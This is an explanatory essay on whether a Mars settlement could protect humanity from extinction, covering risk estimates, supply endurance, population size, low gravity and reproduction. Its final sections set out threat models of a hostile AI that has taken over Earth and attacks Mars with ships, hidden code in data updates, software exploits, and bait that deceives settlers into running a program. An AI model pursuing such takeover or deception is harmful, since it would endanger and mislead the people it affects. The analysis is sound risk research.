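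A refuge on Mars would be needed most if a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, and an attack is more likely than a laboratory accident to do that. This weakens one reply to Thorstad, which is that much of the risk from engineered pandemics comes from laboratory accidents, from which Mars would be fairly safe. If there were nine accidental releases for every attack, and one accident in 1,000 and one attack in 50 killed everyone on Earth, attacks would cause about 69% of the pandemics that did so. If the settlers had a 95% chance of surviving an accident and a 30% chance of surviving an attack, they would survive nearly nine in ten of all releases, but only about half of those that killed everyone on Earth. These numbers are invented, but any figures that made attacks much deadlier than accidents would have a similar effect.

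### How much of the total risk would Mars remove?

Thorstad's doubts about Mars belong to a larger argument about the value of the future. If the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century is worth v, the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%. So someone who thinks the risk is high can consider preventing extinction overwhelmingly important only if they expect the risk to fall steeply soon. Thorstad calls this expectation the time of perils hypothesis.

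The fall in risk would have to be very large. In one of his examples, the risk is 20% per century until it drops, and people today can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries, that cut is worth about 160 centuries of human life. If it drops to 1% per century after 20 centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century.

Thorstad doubts that settling Mars could bring about such a fall in risk. Even if it removed the risk from climate change as well as from natural disasters, the total on Ord's figures would drop by only 0.11 percentage points from about 16.7%, which is less than a hundredth of it. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, keeps the central claim that high risk lowers the value of preventing extinction.

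Mars could remove more than a hundredth of the total risk if a settlement would survive some of the pandemics. If we generously assume that the settlement is already self-sufficient and would outlast every natural disaster, natural pandemic, nuclear war and environmental catastrophe on Ord's list, it would remove about 0.3 percentage points. Surviving half of the engineered pandemics would remove another 1.7 points. Ord also allows a one in 30 chance for unforeseen human-caused dangers, and surviving half of those would remove 1.7 more. The total is about 3.7 points, or just over a fifth of all the risk. That would be a great achievement, but it is far from the steep fall that Thorstad has in mind, and nearly all of it depends on guessing that the settlement would survive half of the engineered pandemics and half of the unforeseen dangers.

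The guess about unforeseen dangers is especially weak. Supporters of settlement often say a second planet protects against threats nobody has thought of. They are probably right about natural threats, but unknown natural threats can't be very likely. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, our species would have had only about a one in 500 million chance of surviving the 2,000 or so centuries it has existed. This calculation is somewhat weaker because only survivors can make it, but other mammal species typically last around a million years, which also suggests a low natural risk.

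Most of the unknown danger therefore comes from technology. Whether a dangerous technology spared Mars would depend on how it worked. One that ruined Earth's air, oceans or farmland would probably not harm the settlers. One that copied itself might, and so might one so useful that the settlers had adopted it too. Settlers trying to stay alive would have strong reasons to import useful inventions quickly, before anyone had discovered their dangers.

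A better reply to Thorstad is that most of the danger from AI may come during the development of superintelligence. If humanity gets through that period safely, a settlement would then remove a larger share of the remaining risk. On the same generous assumptions, Mars would remove about two-fifths of the non-AI risk on Ord's list. This supports settling Mars eventually, but gives little reason to hurry on account of AI.

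Other forecasters put the risks much lower. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people debated and estimated the chance of various disasters. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods, and the rest were experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.0043% from non-human causes such as asteroids, and 0.0018% from natural pathogens. The tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, a narrower outcome than Ord's existential catastrophe. Even so, the gap on engineered pathogens is striking, with the superforecasters' figure more than 300 times lower than his.

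If the superforecasters are right, a settlement immune to all these dangers except AI would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.09 percentage points. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters. The AI specialists among the experts put the risk from AI alone at 3%. Ord and both groups of forecasters disagree widely about the size of the danger, but all rank AI as the largest single threat.

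## Could a Mars settlement survive without supplies from Earth?

With today's technology, a well-stocked Mars settlement might last for years or even decades after its final delivery from Earth, but it would eventually run out of something its people could not make. Nobody has shown how a small population could produce all the computer chips, medicines and seals it would need to survive. Nobody knows whether people can bear and raise healthy children in Martian gravity either, and people in a refuge would have to do so for generations.

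### How long would the stocks last?

Import-free endurance is how long a settlement can last on its stocks and local production after deliveries stop. Turyshev works it out separately for each essential item:

Endurance = (stock − minimum stock) ÷ yearly shortfall

The minimum is the amount the settlers can never draw on, such as the air that fills their buildings. The shortfall is what they lose or use up in a year, plus any extra a growing population needs, minus what they make. If they make enough to cover both, the stock never runs out.

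A settlement cut off from Earth would last only as long as the essential item that runs out first. Suppose the settlers have enough spare parts for six years. If they can make 80% of the parts they need, they take only a fifth as many from the store each year, so the parts last 30 years. But if their water pumps also need a chip that nobody on Mars can make, a six-year supply of the chip still lasts only six years, or less if it deteriorates in storage. The pumps then fail while the store still holds enough of the other parts for another 24 years.

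Recycling makes a settlement's supplies last longer. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of the water it collects. If 1,000 settlers each used four kilograms of water a day and recovered 98% of it, they would lose 29 tonnes a year, and a 200-tonne reserve would last just under seven years. At 99.9% recovery, it would last 137 years. But recycling doesn't have to be perfect, because an ice mine that supplied 30 tonnes a year would replace the water lost at 98% recovery.

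Some reserves last only hours. Turyshev considers 1,000 people in 100,000 cubic metres of sealed air. If the equipment that removes carbon dioxide failed, the gas would rise from a normal level to the top of an illustrative control range in about 16 hours. Oxygen would take nearly five days to fall to a worrying level. The settlers would have to find and isolate each fault and restore the service before the relevant reserve ran out, then refill the reserve before the next fault.

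Settlers would need to last a long time without supplies even if nothing happened to Earth, because one missed launch window would leave 52 months between arrivals. Some medical supplies don't last that long. Turyshev cites a blood analyser on the space station whose test cartridges keep for six months when refrigerated. The analyser also needs regular software updates and an access code. Of the 91 medicines on the station with shelf-life records in 2023, 54 had a maximum labelled life of 36 months or less. Medicines don't become useless on their expiry date, but a stockpile could not protect a settlement for decades.

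### What would 1,000 people need?

Turyshev's main example is a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes of equipment per person. Half of this is industrial machinery, vehicles and tools. The rest is pressurised buildings, farm equipment, power and cooling plants, life support and medical equipment. Turyshev assumes that life-support equipment lasts about ten years, pressurised buildings 50, and most other equipment 20 to 25.

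On those assumptions, the settlers must replace 1.51 tonnes of equipment per resident each year. Growth of 1% a year adds 0.30 tonnes, for a total of about 1.8 tonnes per resident, or 1,810 tonnes for the settlement. Nobody has measured how long such equipment would last on Mars. The requirement is 1.2 tonnes per resident with the longest lifetimes that Turyshev considers and 3.3 tonnes with the shortest.

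The settlement uses an average of 11.8 megawatts (MW) of electricity if all its equipment comes from Earth. More than half of that, 6.7 MW, powers lamps for the crops. The rest runs the dehumidifiers, the air and water plants, the kitchens, the clinic and other services. Making all the replacement equipment on Mars adds nearly 8 MW, for a total of 19.5 MW. Under NASA's more recent specification, a reactor on the Moon's surface must produce at least 0.1 MW, and the settlement would need about 195 reactors of that size. Imported reactor cores could last for decades, but the settlers would eventually have to make their own fuel or switch to solar panels, which also wear out.

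A factory that is too small would never equip the settlement, however long it ran. Let K be the mass of working equipment, P the amount the settlers make each year, and δ the share that wears out each year, which is about 5% in this example. The stock then changes at the rate:

dK/dt = P − δK

The stock of equipment, K, stops growing when wear equals production, at K = P/δ, where P is annual production and δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes a year can maintain only about 19,900 tonnes of equipment, less than the 30,000 tonnes that 1,000 people need. A factory that makes 3,000 tonnes a year, starting with 3,000 tonnes of equipment, reaches 30,000 tonnes in about 13 years.

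The same equation suggests that if ships stopped coming to a settlement that made only two-thirds of its replacements, its equipment would wear down over decades to a level that could support about 660 people. Some of the settlers might live through that slow decline. Running out of the chip in the water pumps would be much more sudden and could kill everyone.

### Why making 90% of supplies is not 90% independence

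If the settlers made 90% of their replacement equipment by mass, they would need only 181 tonnes a year from Earth instead of 1,810. The easiest things to make locally are mostly heavy, such as walls, frames, tanks and glass. The hardest are often light, including electronics, medicines, seals, and the catalysts that drive chemical reactions in air-processing equipment. A ten-tonne tank is useless if nobody can replace the seal in its valve. Turyshev points out that a factory can make 99% of its products by mass and still depend completely on imports for the last 1%.

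A small factory in Turyshev's paper shows how this dependence can be hidden. It makes 100 tonnes of finished goods a year, enough to replace all imports of those goods, but it needs 16 tonnes a year of imported materials and replacement parts to keep running. If only the finished goods were counted, the settlement would appear self-sufficient in them, but it would soon be unable to keep making them if shipments stopped.

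Cheap rockets could make this dependence last longer. The final 1% of the equipment would weigh about 18 tonnes a year, or 39 tonnes per launch window, which is less than half the load of a ship that carries 100 tonnes. Importing those items would cost far less than building a chip factory on Mars. Turyshev notes that cheaper deliveries make living on Mars easier but weaken the financial case for making things there. Settlers who wanted to be independent would have to pay for factories that lost money as long as Earth was safe.

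They could instead stockpile the light items. A hundred years' worth of the final 1% would weigh about 1,800 tonnes, or 18 shiploads, compared with the 30,000 tonnes of equipment the settlement needs anyway. Stockpiling would work well for goods that keep, such as bearings and perhaps many chips, but not for most medicines and laboratory chemicals, or for seals that harden with age. It would also fail if a design fault ruined the whole stock.

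A stockpile has to cover bad luck as well as average use. Turyshev considers 20 machines that each fail about once in 30 years. Over five years without deliveries, the settlers should expect three or four failures, but they need eight spares to be more than 99% sure of having enough. If they could make or repair a replacement in about five weeks, they would need only one spare. Good workshops can therefore replace much of the stockpile.

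A century of stocks would give the settlers that long to learn to make what they lacked. They might manage with crude chips and a short list of medicines. If Earth became safe again, some of them might also be able to return, provided they still had working ships and fuel. A refuge could therefore save humanity even if it still depended on Earth when the supply ships stopped, as long as its industry grew faster than its stocks ran down.

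To be fully independent, the settlers would also have to replace the machines that make the machines. Suppose a workshop wears out four tonnes of machine tools for every ten tonnes it makes. It has six tonnes left for other uses. If it wears out ten, it has nothing left, however hard its staff work. Turyshev extends this to a whole economy. Let x be the list of everything the settlers make in a year, d the list of what they need for living and replacing equipment, and A a table of how much of each product goes into making the others. The settlers can supply themselves only if:

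x − Ax ≥ d

This has to hold for every essential product separately, so a surplus of steel can't make up for a shortage of catalysts. Turyshev cautions that passing this test on paper doesn't prove that anyone can run a chip or medicine factory on Mars.

Proving a settlement safe through experience alone would take far too long. To show with 95% confidence that a settlement had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophic failure for a century, engineers would need about 30,000 years of failure-free operation, added up over many independent habitats of the same design. A decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that a settlement would survive the following century. Engineers would therefore have to rely mostly on testing components, causing faults on purpose and calculating how failures might combine.

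### How many people would it take?

Published figures range from 22 people to a million, mainly because they answer different questions.

| Figure | What it describes | Help from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 22 people | A crew that keeps at least ten members for 28 years | Food and new settlers |
| 110 people | A group with enough working hours for every essential task | None once the base is running |
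| About 390 or 1,990 breeding adults | A population that limits inbreeding to 5% or 1% over 40 generations | Not considered |
| 1,000,000 people | Musk's idea of a self-sustaining city | None |

The figure of 22 comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023). An agent-based model simulates each person separately. In this one, each settler has one of four personality types and a mix of two skills. Settlers pair up to work, and accidents and lost shipments put them under stress. Arguello and colleagues ran the model five times for each starting number of settlers. They called a settlement stable if it kept at least ten people for 28 years, or recovered within about 18 months when it fell below ten.

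The smallest group that passed started with 22 people, but groups of 26 and 38 failed. Each size was run only five times, so luck could easily have decided the result, and there is probably nothing special about 22. All the groups that started with more than 50 people passed. More importantly, ships brought food every 78 weeks and sometimes four more settlers, and the model is about how a mining crew copes with stress. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many people could live without supplies from Earth.

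The figure of 110 is much more relevant, because it comes from a model of settlers who have lost Earth's help. The model, published in 2020, compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have. After sleep, meals, washing and an allowance for children and old people, about 31% of the group's total time is available for work, which includes childcare and cooking. Larger groups need fewer hours per person because they can share equipment and specialise. For a group of n people, the model divides the hours each person would need alone by:

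n^α

The exponent α depends on the task. For making oxygen it is 0.7, so supplying 100 people takes about four times as much work as supplying one. For building homes it is 0.3, so housing 100 people takes about 25 times as much work as housing one. In the model, 110 people is the smallest group with enough working hours to do all the tasks.

The total is so low partly because the settlers give up most modern technology. They have no computers or robots, grow food in sunlit glass greenhouses and filter water through natural materials. They would therefore not need many kinds of chip, or the lamps that use most of the electricity in Turyshev's settlement. But they would still have to make solar cells and spacesuits with simple tools, and the model assumes that they could. The settlers spend about half of their working time on childcare, health care, meals and other social tasks, which leaves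 an average of about 17 people at any moment to run all the farms, mines, furnaces, workshops and building sites.

The answer is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated hours. Doubling the time for every task would raise the minimum to about 300 people if all work became easier to share at the rate assumed for oxygen, or to about 1,100 at the rate assumed for building homes. The model also leaves out epidemics, feuds and the loss of essential equipment. It reasonably supports the claim that a few hundred people might be enough to do the work of living simply on Mars, assuming such a life is possible there.

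Musk's proposed city of a million people would follow the opposite strategy and keep a modern industrial economy. Turyshev scales up the 1,000-person example to a million and finds that the city would need 30 million tonnes of equipment, 50 square kilometres of crops and 19.5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what Poland uses. If the city grew steadily to that size over a century and imported all its equipment, it would need about 18,100 cargo landings of 100 tonnes each in the final year. It would have to make most of its own equipment long before it was finished.

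### Could robots replace a large workforce?

The argument for a large population is that a settlement would need many specialists. Turyshev calculates that it takes nearly five workers to staff one position around the clock, allowing for leave, training and absences. If half of a 1,000-person settlement worked, they could fill only about 100 such positions. Those would have to include power, air and water plant operators, surgeons, farmers, chemists and toolmakers. Each speciality would also need deputies and apprentices, because a skill that only one person has could be lost in a single accident.

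A million people could fill about 100,000 positions, but even that might not be enough for a modern economy. No country of a million people makes all its own chips, medicines and machinery, though this is partly because importing many of them is cheaper. Settlers could also choose a few standard designs and do without most consumer goods. They would still need some version of each essential industry, and a chip factory that makes a thousandth as many chips isn't a thousand times easier to run.

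Robots could reduce the number of workers a settlement needs. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) proposes building a robotic industry on the Moon that could eventually copy itself. He cites a Japanese factory where robots built about 50 other robots per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. According to Metzger, machines could already do at least 85% of the work of making electronics, electrical equipment and machinery in 2016. If robots did nine-tenths of the work in Turyshev's settlement, its 500 workers could run as much industry as 5,000 could without robots.

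The starting equipment might also be fairly light. A 1980 study that Metzger describes concluded that a self-copying lunar factory would need 100 tonnes of machinery from Earth, and each new copy would still need a fifth of its mass from Earth. Metzger and colleagues modelled a more gradual approach, in which simple machines make parts for better ones. In their model, 12 tonnes delivered over a few decades grew into 150 tonnes of factory equipment, and 42 tonnes grew into as much as 100,000 tonnes.

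Metzger calls this model simplistic and says it was meant only to encourage a larger study. Turyshev shows how sensitive such plans are to ordinary setbacks. His example is a published design for a 7.7-tonne starter set with eight 3D printers, which is designed to make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. If the printers run at a fifth of the planned speed, for 40% of the time instead of 70%, and one part in five fails inspection, output falls to 2.2 tonnes. Such a shortfall would slow every stage of growth that depends on machines making more machines.

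The lunar plan also relies on people to deal with problems. Operators on Earth would control the first robots, which is practical because a signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return. The round trip to Mars takes 6 to 44 minutes, so the settlers would have to control the robots themselves or rely on AI to do it. Metzger also expects the work to go much better with astronauts nearby to repair the machines. Settlers could make those repairs on Mars, but there would be few of them and they would have other work to do.

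Robots would do less to solve the shortage of parts, because they contain chips, motors, sensors and bearings, which are among the hardest things to make on Mars. A settlement that replaced workers with robots might need fewer people but more imports, at least until the robots could make all their own parts. The Japanese factory does not show that they can, because making a robot in a factory is much easier than making it from ore. Robots are therefore a strong reason to think a settlement could manage with fewer than a million people, but a much weaker reason to think it could survive without Earth.

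### Gravity and radiation

Settlers could protect themselves from radiation with soil, but they would need a lot of it. Turyshev puts the dose from cosmic rays on the Martian surface at 232 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundred times the average natural dose on Earth. A thin shield can increase the dose, because cosmic rays that hit it produce showers of other particles. Under the equivalent of about ten centimetres of rock, the calculated dose rises to 295 millisieverts a year.

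Turyshev's design aims to keep the radiation dose to ten millisieverts a year, which is not a proven safe limit. This would take about 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre, or 157 tonnes per person if each had 25 square metres of protected space. Machines that moved 100 tonnes a day could cover the living space of 1,000 people in a little over four years. With a thicker roof, equivalent to three metres of rock, each settler could spend about 45 minutes a day outside without exceeding ten millisieverts a year. People who worked outdoors full time would receive a much higher dose, so robots or shielded vehicles would have to do most of that work.

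Low gravity is a harder problem because settlers can't be shielded from it. Astronauts lose muscle and bone in weightlessness, and it isn't clear how much of that loss Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's (0.38 g), would prevent. In one experiment, researchers kept mice in orbit in centrifuges that simulated different levels of gravity. Mice at 0.67 g kept normal muscle function and muscle fibres by the measures tested, while mice at 0.33 g were only partly protected. The level needed to preserve muscle could lie anywhere between the two, and Mars is near the bottom of that range.

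Other organs may need a different level of gravity. In two missions, mice kept at the Moon's gravity for 25 or 26 days had 28% to 30% less spongy bone in their thighs than mice on the ground. Adults who lost some muscle and bone on Mars might still manage well there, because their bodies would also weigh less. Children are a greater worry because their bones, muscles, hearts and sense of balance would have to develop at 0.38 g.

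If Martian gravity proved too weak, the settlers could add to it by spinning part of a building. Turyshev calculates that a centrifuge on Mars would need a radius of about 207 metres to reach 1 g at two turns a minute, and its floor would have to tilt by about 68 degrees. Short sessions might not be enough. Thirty minutes a day in a centrifuge did not fully protect volunteers in a 60-day study who stayed in bed to imitate weightlessness. If pregnant women and children had to live in the centrifuge, it would become another essential machine that the settlers had to be able to repair and replace.

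### Can people have children there?

No human has gone through pregnancy or birth in space, and no child has grown up in low gravity. According to *The Critical Role of Enhanced OXPHOS and Mitochondrial Hyperpolarization*, a study of how eggs mature in simulated weightlessness, no mammal has reproduced successfully in space either. Rodents that mated in orbit showed early signs of pregnancy after they landed, but the embryos stopped developing.

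The first stages of embryonic development may not need gravity. *Spaceborne and spaceborn*, a review of pregnancy during interplanetary flight, points out that gravity is negligible at the scale of an early embryo compared with the forces between molecules and at surfaces. On the space station, two-cell mouse embryos have developed into blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that implant in the womb.

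Experiments on Earth with a clinostat are less encouraging. This machine simulates weightlessness by constantly turning samples so that gravity pulls on them from every direction in turn. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* describes one such experiment on mouse embryos. After 96 hours, 30% of the embryos in the clinostat had become blastocysts, compared with 57% in normal gravity. When researchers transferred blastocysts from each group to female mice, 16% of those from the clinostat led to live births, compared with 37% of those from normal gravity. The turning might have caused some of the harm, and Martian gravity would be a milder change than weightlessness, so these figures can't be used to predict birth rates on Mars.

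The most worrying new result appeared in the journal *PNAS* on 30 June 2026. According to Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids*, female mice that had spent 42 days on the space station were about as fertile as mice that had stayed on Earth. But their children and grandchildren had fewer and smaller litters and lower levels of important reproductive hormones. Turyshev adds that the grandchildren had fewer eggs in reserve.

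The females were not pregnant in space, but they carried the eggs that became their children. The grandchildren were therefore the first generation that did not fly in any form, so the harm found in them seems to have been passed down. This could have happened through damaged DNA, changes in how genes work, conditions in the womb or the mothers' behaviour. The experiment can't separate these causes, or show whether the original harm came from radiation, weightlessness or the stress of launch and landing. If radiation was responsible, the settlers could dig deeper shelters, but if it was weightlessness, it is unclear how much of the harm Martian gravity would prevent.

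Two Chinese experiments concern even earlier stages. Xinhua's *Mouse embryo experiment on China's space station sheds light on life development* (2026) describes mouse embryos that researchers grew in a small automated chamber on the station and brought back to Earth on 29 May. The team took images of the developing embryos and planned to compare the preserved samples with others grown on the ground. Shi (2026), in *Chinese scientists have bad news on having babies in space*, reports that researchers turned human embryonic stem cells into germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm. Neither experiment could show whether a woman can carry a baby to term on Mars.

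*Technologized Reproduction in Space*, a 2026 ethics paper, makes a case for assisted reproduction. The obstacles it lists include bodies that float apart during sex, lower sperm counts and disrupted menstrual cycles. Most of these come from weightlessness and should be less serious on Mars, which has some gravity. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) could avoid some of the rest, but children would still have to be carried and raised on Mars. IVF would also make every birth depend on hormones, laboratory supplies and specialists, which an isolated settlement would find hard to replace.

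Researchers could learn much more from animals before any child was born on Mars. Turyshev proposes raising rodents through complete life cycles in orbiting centrifuges at six levels of gravity, including 0.38 g. To test whether each group was acceptably close to normal on a single measure, the trial would need about 69 independent animals of each sex at each level, or 828 in all. It would need more if some were littermates, because siblings resemble one another. Even a good result in mice would leave uncertainty about humans, whose pregnancies last about 13 times as long, so the first children born on Mars would be part of an experiment they could not consent to.

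### Enough people for the next generation

A population can have healthy children and still be too small to avoid inbreeding. The usual measure, F, is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestral copy. It is 6.25% for the children of first cousins. With N breeding adults in each generation, the average after G generations is:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G

Turyshev uses this to calculate that keeping F below 5% for 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, would take about 390 breeding adults. Keeping it below 1% would take about 1,990. Neither limit is a known safety threshold. With 110 breeding adults, F would reach about 17%, higher than the 12.5% for children of half-siblings. With 22, it would reach about 60%.

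N is the effective population size, which is usually well below the number of residents. It excludes children, old people, and adults who never have children. An uneven mix of sexes also lowers it. For example, 10 men and 100 women have an effective size of about 36. A settlement might therefore need well over 1,000 residents to reach an effective size of 390.

Frozen sperm and embryos could supply much of the genetic diversity that a small settlement would lack, and they weigh almost nothing. Freeze-dried mouse sperm that spent five years and ten months on the space station still produced healthy-looking offspring after fertilisation on Earth. Inbreeding also does its harm slowly, whereas a breakdown in the air supply equipment could kill the settlers within days. A settlement that had just lost contact with Earth would therefore need spare parts much more urgently than genetic diversity.

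A shortage of young adults could become serious within a few decades. Turyshev models a simplified population of 1,000 in which births fall by a quarter for five years and then recover. The total shrinks by only 1.7% at first, so the settlers might hardly notice. But 20 years later, a quarter fewer people reach adulthood each year for five years, and births fall again because there are fewer parents. If ships stopped coming from Earth, no new settlers could fill the gap, and a smaller generation would have to learn all the same jobs.

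## Could a hostile AI on Earth reach Mars?

After meeting Elon Musk at a conference in 2012, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis visited SpaceX's rocket factory. Over lunch, Musk told him he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk had not thought of that danger and was speechless, as Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a history of the AI industry for *The New York Times*. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

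Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson tells the story a little differently in *The Control Key*. In his version, Musk's reasons for going to Mars were the risks of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. The difference matters because a danger confined to Earth is another reason to settle Mars, but a settlement may not protect against an AI that can follow the settlers.

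The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of both DeepMind and SpaceX, believes the objection changed Musk's mind. In a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat, excerpted in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), Thiel said that Musk went quiet when Hassabis made his point and took until 2024 to process it. UnHerd (2025) quotes Thiel as saying that 2024 was the year Musk "stopped believing in Mars", and that Musk had told him there was nowhere to go. But Thiel was talking mainly about Mars as a political escape. According to Thiel, Musk came to believe that the "socialist" US government and "woke" AI would follow the settlers, which is a different concern from an AI that kills everyone.

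Musk disputed the idea that he had overlooked the problem. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), an article from a retailer of Tesla accessories, quotes a post of 25 July 2026 in which he wrote that he had "always known" that dangers from Earth would threaten Mars too. He argues that the difficult journey improves the settlers' odds. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Won't 'Forget' About Mars* (2026) quotes him as saying that a pandemic would face an automatic six-month quarantine, and that even an AI attack at the speed of light "can potentially be stopped", because Mars is about 4 to 20 light-minutes away. Benzinga adds that his SpaceX pay package includes a target for a permanent human colony on Mars, so he also has a financial reason to defend the plan.

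Musk's reply is easier to accept if the AI is still fighting people on Earth than if it has already won. But a refuge is meant for the case where the AI has won, because q, the conditional survival probability, is the settlers' chance of surviving once Earth's population is gone. By then the AI would probably control Earth's launch sites, factories and radio antennas, and nobody on Earth would be left to interfere.

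### Sending machines

Unlike most infections, a machine can stay dormant for the whole journey and work just as well when it arrives. Musk's pandemic example is persuasive because the flight acts as a quarantine, but the flight would only delay a hostile AI.

Launch windows would not stop machines either. Leaving outside a window takes more fuel or a longer flight. A long flight is hard for settlers, because they need air and food and absorb radiation the whole way, but a ship of machines could take one. It would also carry no life support, which leaves more of its mass for fuel if speed matters.

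An AI that controlled Earth could wait for a launch window more easily than settlers who need a spare pump before the old one fails. It would have no such deadline unless it feared that the settlers were preparing to act against it. If it took over just before a window opened, its ships could arrive about six months later. If it had just missed one, it could build a fleet during the 26 months before the next, and the ships would arrive after about 32 months. The average delay would be about 19 months, which is very little protection for a refuge that has to last for generations.

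A hostile AI might not have to build much of a space programme of its own. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google also plans to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. In an interview quoted by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk predicts that within five years SpaceX will launch more AI into space each year than the total then running on Earth, and he thinks 20 to 30 Starships could do it. His forecasts are often too early, but any transport system that could supply a Martian city could also carry an attack on it.

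An attack could also begin with a small force. Metzger suggests sending starter kits for self-copying factories to other star systems, to prepare planets before people arrive. An AI could land a similar kit on an empty part of Mars. The planet has about as much surface as Earth has dry land, and a settlement of 1,000 people could not patrol it, though satellites would help. The setbacks that make self-copying factories difficult for settlers would also slow the AI, but it could keep trying after several failures.

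The settlers might well see the ships coming. A spacecraft leaving Earth has to fire its engines with nothing to hide behind, and once the engines stop, its path is easy to predict. A good telescope on Mars could give months of warning. People on Earth might not get that warning, because an attack there could begin close by. But a small, cold spacecraft is much harder to spot after its engines stop, and one of the usual supply ships would not look like an attack.

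Even if the settlers saw a ship coming, they would also need weapons that could destroy it in flight, and building them would take labour and materials from farms and life support. If each craft had an independent 90% chance of being destroyed and the AI sent 30, the chance that at least one arrived would be about 96%. Even an unarmed craft could do great damage, and people living in pressurised buildings couldn't withstand many impacts. At the speed at which ships typically reach Mars, about 5.7 kilometres a second, an object that hit the ground without slowing down would release about as much energy as four times its weight in TNT.

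### Sending signals

A radio signal reaches Mars about 12,000 to 86,000 times as fast as a six-month flight. Musk claims that settlers would still have time to stop an attack. Whether they would depends on the kind of attack.

Distance alone gives the settlers no head start, because a warning from Earth travels at the same speed as the signal the AI would use to attack. If someone sends a warning an hour before the AI sends its signal, it arrives an hour earlier, whether the planets are 4 light-minutes apart or 20. A settlement in Australia would get the same hour's notice. If nobody on Earth notices the AI's plans, or nobody lives long enough to report them, the settlers get no warning.

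The delay does slow an attacker who has to respond to what the defenders do. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer system usually takes many attempts, each of which depends on the result of the last. An attacker on Earth would wait 6 to 44 minutes for each result from Mars. A hundred exchanges would take 10 to 73 hours, compared with seconds or minutes if the target were on Earth. An alert operator might notice the attack in that time and switch off the receiver.

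This advantage disappears once the attacker has a capable program running on Mars, because the program can make decisions without waiting for Earth. Sending it could take longer than the light delay. A trained AI model that filled one terabyte would take about nine days to arrive over a link of ten megabits a second, or 22 hours over one ten times as fast. The settlers could interrupt the transfer if they knew what it was, but they might not know if the same link carried all their news, entertainment and technical manuals. Fortune (2017) describes a question-and-answer session in which Musk discussed whether settlers might use a compressed version of the internet. A daily update to such a copy would be a good place to hide an attack.

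### An attack by message alone

Alexey Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* gives the most developed analysis of an attack carried out only by signal. In SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, astronomers look for signals from alien civilisations. Turchin asks what would happen if they found a signal that contained a hostile AI.

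In this scenario, the aliens first build a beacon to attract attention. They place a weaker transmitter nearby, which carries much more information. Its message begins with pictures that teach the receivers a simple language and then the symbols for electronic parts. The message then describes a basic computer, which people can simulate on their own computers, and supplies an AI program to run on it. It also contains bait to get people to run the program. Once running, the AI deceives its hosts, gains control of factories and uses the solar system's materials to send the same message to other civilisations.

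Turchin's scenario requires an alien civilisation that is close enough to transmit an AI but too far away to travel easily. The AI must be small enough to transmit, and the civilisation must choose to attack. Turchin concludes that this combination is not very probable and that the risk may be minor, but that it justifies precautions because it could end in extinction.

Most of the reasons for doubt disappear when the sender is an AI on Earth and the receivers are people on Mars. The scenario assumes that an AI has taken over Earth, so the sender's existence is not in question. The AI needs no beacon because the settlers' antennas already point towards Earth. It also doesn't need to send picture lessons or computer designs, because it can use the settlers' languages and has the manuals for their machines.

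That last difference also weakens an objection from programmers. The physicist Richard Carrigan warned that an alien signal might infect computers directly. Programmers replied that ordinary computers keep data separate from programs, and that aliens could not guess how human programming languages work. Turchin largely accepts the objection, so his scenario relies on people to run the program. But an AI on Earth could study copies of the settlers' software for flaws and design a message that made a receiving computer run hidden instructions, as criminals already do with infected files. It might therefore succeed without any human mistake.

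If a hostile AI did need the settlers' help, it could use bait. Turchin describes four kinds, and each has a plausible version for Mars.

| Bait | In Turchin's scenario | A version for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian aid | A gift that will solve medical and energy problems | A repair for a failing air plant |
| Absolute power | Power over the other receivers | Control of the settlement for one faction |
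| An unknown threat | Protection from an enemy civilisation | Software to defend against the AI on Earth |
| The galactic internet | Access to a network after building a better receiver | An update needed to stay in touch with survivors |

The bait could work even if most people resisted it. Turchin points out that if tens of thousands of people have the program, somebody will probably run it out of curiosity. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of running it, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% for a group of ten and 63% for a group of 1,000. Rivalry adds to the risk, because a country that suspects another of decoding the message may rush to decode and run it first, even if its rival promises not to run anything. Several towns on Mars, each with its own antenna, could end up in the same race.

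Turchin describes a situation in which running the program would be reasonable. If a civilisation has only a 1% chance of surviving on its own, and a message is equally likely to save or kill it, accepting the message raises its chance of survival to 50%. Settlers who were running out of essential parts might reason in the same way. A sender that had just killed everyone on Earth would be very unlikely to be offering help, so 50% would be far too high an estimate, but the settlers could correct it only if they knew who was sending the message.

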